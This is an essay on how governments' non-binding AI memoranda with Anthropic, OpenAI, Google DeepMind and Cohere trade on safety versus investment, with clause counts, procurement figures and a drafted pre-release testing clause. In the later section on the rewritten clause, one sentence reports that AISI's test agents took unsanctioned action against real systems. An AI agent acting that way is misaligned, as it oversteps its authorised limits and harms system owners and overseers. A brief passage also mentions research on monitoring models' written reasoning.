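| Australian Government and Anthropic | Talks on infrastructure, possible public-service projects | Usage data, compliance with data-centre expectations | Technical exchanges with safety bodies | No | None | None |

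The British government and Google DeepMind also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts. Australia similarly ruled out any preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. These terms protect fair competition, but they mean a company loses no public business under the agreement if it turns government testers away.

Canada signed its memorandum with Cohere in August 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes plans to use AI in the public service and help Canada export it. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reports that the agreement is non-binding and that Ottawa had not yet awarded any contracts through it. A separate partnership, announced that June, covered research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.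 The AI minister's press secretary told BetaKit that considering Canadian technology for public use helps build its credibility abroad. So Ottawa knew its endorsement had value to Cohere, but its announcement of the memorandum mentions no safety duty in return.

Singapore's agreement with Anthropic, signed in October 2026, may go a little further. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) adds that the agreement covers incident response. This could mean that Anthropic must tell Singapore about incidents, which would be a real safety term, or just that the two sides will help each other after one.

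Other governments have signed agreements with similar aims. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to cooperate with Japan's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models. That autumn, OpenAI signed agreements with South Korea's science ministry, mainly about data centres, and with the Greek government, mainly about schools and start-ups.

### Counting the clauses

Counting what the parties plan to do gives a rough comparison of the governments' priorities. The count below treats each bullet point or numbered clause as one item, or each sentence in the Google DeepMind text, which has neither. It leaves out introductions, shared values and legal terms, and puts every other item under its main subject. "Investment" includes infrastructure and support for local business, "public services" includes defence and schools, and "safety" includes security research and cyber defence.

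| Agreement | Investment | Public services | Safety | Science, skills and economic data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| UK and Cohere | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| UK and OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| UK and Google DeepMind | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Australia and Anthropic | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| All five | 11 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 47 |

Safety accounts for 23% of the items, the same share as investment. Counting sentences gives the Google DeepMind agreement extra weight, but safety's share is still 21% when that agreement is excluded.

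Some items could go under more than one subject. For example, Australia put a clause about Anthropic's possible expansion in the country under a safety heading because the clause also mentions safety research. The table lists it under investment.

A bigger problem is that the count gives vague hopes the same weight as firm promises. One strict clause on testing before release would be worth more than all eleven safety items. Only the item on priority access gives government testers access to models, and the rest cover research, information exchange and cyber defence.

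### How much a government's custom is worth

A government that buys AI services can also set terms as a customer. Britain's spending on Anthropic or OpenAI is hard to establish. According to *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), British public bodies awarded £5.2 billion of AI contracts between January 2018 and October 2026. Neither developer is among the ten largest suppliers. The tenth won £111 million, so neither developer can have won more than that in its own name.

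At $1.35 to the pound, £111 million is about $150 million. According to Sacra, Anthropic's customers that spent at least $100,000 a year paid it $26.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, which was 74% of its revenue. Its total revenue was therefore about $35.3 billion. Even if Britain had spent the whole £111 million on Anthropic in those twelve months, the share would be:

*$150 million ÷ $35.3 billion = 0.4%*

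The real share of direct contracts is probably far lower, because the limit covers almost nine years of awards. But public bodies also buy AI through resellers, and those sales do not appear under the developer's name.

Contracts Finder (2026), the British government's contracts website, gives the price of one such purchase, a £700,000 deal with the reseller Softcat for six months of AI coding assistants for software teams across the public sector. The deal covers a range of products, but if all the money had gone to Anthropic and the government had kept buying at the same rate for a year, it would have spent about $1.9 million, or 0.005% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, and they spend $2.2 million on average. This purchase would therefore make the British public sector an ordinary large customer.

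The government could gain more bargaining power by buying centrally. Public bodies awarded more than £1.5 billion of AI contracts in the first ten months of 2026, equal to about 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue. But most of this money goes to other kinds of supplier, and the government could not spend it all on a chatbot. The American government does buy centrally, and in October 2026 it got a 40% discount on several Claude products, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. It could presumably have asked for a concession other than price.

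A purchaser with a share of 0.4% or less can set conditions for the product it buys, but it cannot expect a developer to change how it trains its models or to delay a worldwide release. It could, for example, require the supplier to report incidents that affect the service, give notice before replacing the model and let AISI test each new version before civil servants use it. Banks and hospitals might then copy these conditions. Procurement law generally requires conditions to relate to the contract, which these do. A demand to inspect a model that the government is not buying would be much harder to defend.

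Public contracts should matter more to a smaller company such as Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Hemmadi of *The Logic* that the public sector was "not a huge piece of our business at present", but the company hoped for more. Ottawa has since become a prospective shareholder as well as a customer. CanadaBuys' *PR22111* records that the industry department bought Cohere's workplace software, North, without open competition. The department's justification was that Cohere held exclusive rights, which weakens the government's threat to buy elsewhere.

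### What Parliament and a consultancy found

When Britain signed its agreement with OpenAI, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, called it "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees on data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*.

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the UK government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, named none in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He referred the MP to the published agreements and gave examples of joint work, including an assistant that Anthropic is developing for GOV.UK. He also mentioned flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed with AISI's help.

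Another question that day was how many of the government's AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in Britain. Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*, did not give a number. He listed five companies with offices or headquarters in the country and mentioned OpenAI's plans for a large research hub in London. He seems to have seen the companies' expansion as part of what Britain was getting.

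Later that month, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the technology department had "not undertaken any trials" under the OpenAI agreement in more than seven months. The department disclosed this in reply to a freedom of information request from Valliance, a consultancy that describes itself as "AI-native" and may have a commercial interest in the subject. The reply covers only that department, and Narayan had just told Parliament that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. But it suggests that the agreement had produced little in the department that signed it.

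In June the UK government published another memorandum, this one with the voice-generation company ElevenLabs (*Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities*, 2026). In July the Commons committee concluded that the government lacked a framework for its technology partnerships, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

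### Whether the agreements were worth signing

The best argument for these agreements is that they can lead to something more useful. On the day Britain announced its agreement with Google DeepMind, AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a second one, for research. The second agreement covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Anthropic likewise says its work on the GOV.UK assistant builds on its memorandum. Ministers can also sign these agreements without waiting for Parliament, which is an advantage when developers release new models every few months.

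It is less clear that the agreements gave testers more access. AISI had tested an Anthropic model before the memorandum with Anthropic, and had worked with Google DeepMind for two years before the memorandum with Google DeepMind. Personal contacts and goodwill may have improved in ways outsiders cannot see. But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access, AISI could not point to any deadline or right in the memorandum that the company had ignored.

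Critics object that governments endorse companies in exchange for unenforceable promises. City AM's *Labour's OpenAI deal lacks transparency* notes that the OpenAI agreement has no legal enforcement mechanism, while its supporters in government saw it as a sign that Britain wanted to be a global centre for AI. The criticism is a little unfair, because the governments promised almost nothing enforceable either. But they did give the companies publicity at a moment when they could have asked for something specific in return.

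After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada got more specific promises from OpenAI without a memorandum. Besides the report on its detection systems, the company agreed to look at how Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing could help review high-risk cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. But these promises were also loosely worded. In April, AI minister Evan Solomon said the country's safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). At the end of that month, Lethbridge News Now reported that the institute was still trying to get access. A written definition of "protocols" would have made it easier to tell which account was right.

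### One clause, rewritten

The promise of "priority technical access" is the best candidate for an enforceable safety term, because Google has already accepted the idea. As written, it leaves open whether AISI gets a model before release, for how long, and whether Google switches the safeguards off. An enforceable version could read:

1. *Duty.* Google gives AISI access to every new frontier model for 20 working days, including a version without safeguards. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that beats Google's last tested model on an agreed set of hacking and biology tests.
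2. *Trigger.* The 20 days must end before Google releases the model to customers in any country. If Google keeps the model in-house, they must end within three months of its first use in the company's research.
3. *Evidence.* AISI records when it received the model and what kind of access it had. Google lists any changes it made after the tests, and an outside evaluator whom both sides accept confirms that the released model is otherwise the one AISI tested.
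4. *Remedy.* If Google misses a deadline, AISI gives it five working days to provide access. After that, the government suspends the benefits in clause 5 until AISI has had its 20 days. Google can ask an arbitrator to review the suspension within two weeks.
5. *Asset withheld.* During a suspension, public bodies place no new orders for services that run on the untested model, and ministers give Google's British data centres no new help with power or grid connections. Existing services continue.

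The parties would have to put this clause in a contract and drop two of the memorandum's general terms, the one that makes the whole text non-binding and the one that prevents the government from treating Google differently when it buys services. The government could lawfully refuse to buy a model because nobody had tested it, but could less easily refuse to buy one Gemini model because Google had withheld another. The clause therefore also relies on help for data centres, where ministers have more discretion.

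The government could carry out this threat without depriving hospitals and schools of the services they already had. AISI could also run its tests during the 30 days that Washington asks for.

Google might still refuse, because a version without safeguards would be dangerous if someone stole it, and AISI's own test agents have taken unsanctioned action against real systems. If Google accepted the clause, the ten other countries with testing bodies could ask for the same, and a rival that had not signed could release its models sooner. Britain could address the concern about rivals by offering every developer the same contract.

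The US government could also tell Google to withhold a model from AISI, as it asked other developers to do in September 2026. Google would then lose the benefits for complying with its own government. It would probably ask for an exception, but a broad one would let Washington make the clause ineffective. A reasonable compromise would exempt Google from damages but still keep the untested model out of public services.

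Google also has little to lose by refusing. It isn't among the ten largest suppliers in Piggott's tracker either, and even £111 million of British contracts in a single year would be less than 0.04% of the about $400 billion its parent company, Alphabet, took in in 2025. Help with a grid connection could be worth much more, but only if Google wanted to build another data centre in Britain. Google would probably accept the duty for models it is about to release, since it already gives AISI some access, and resist it most strongly for models it keeps in-house.
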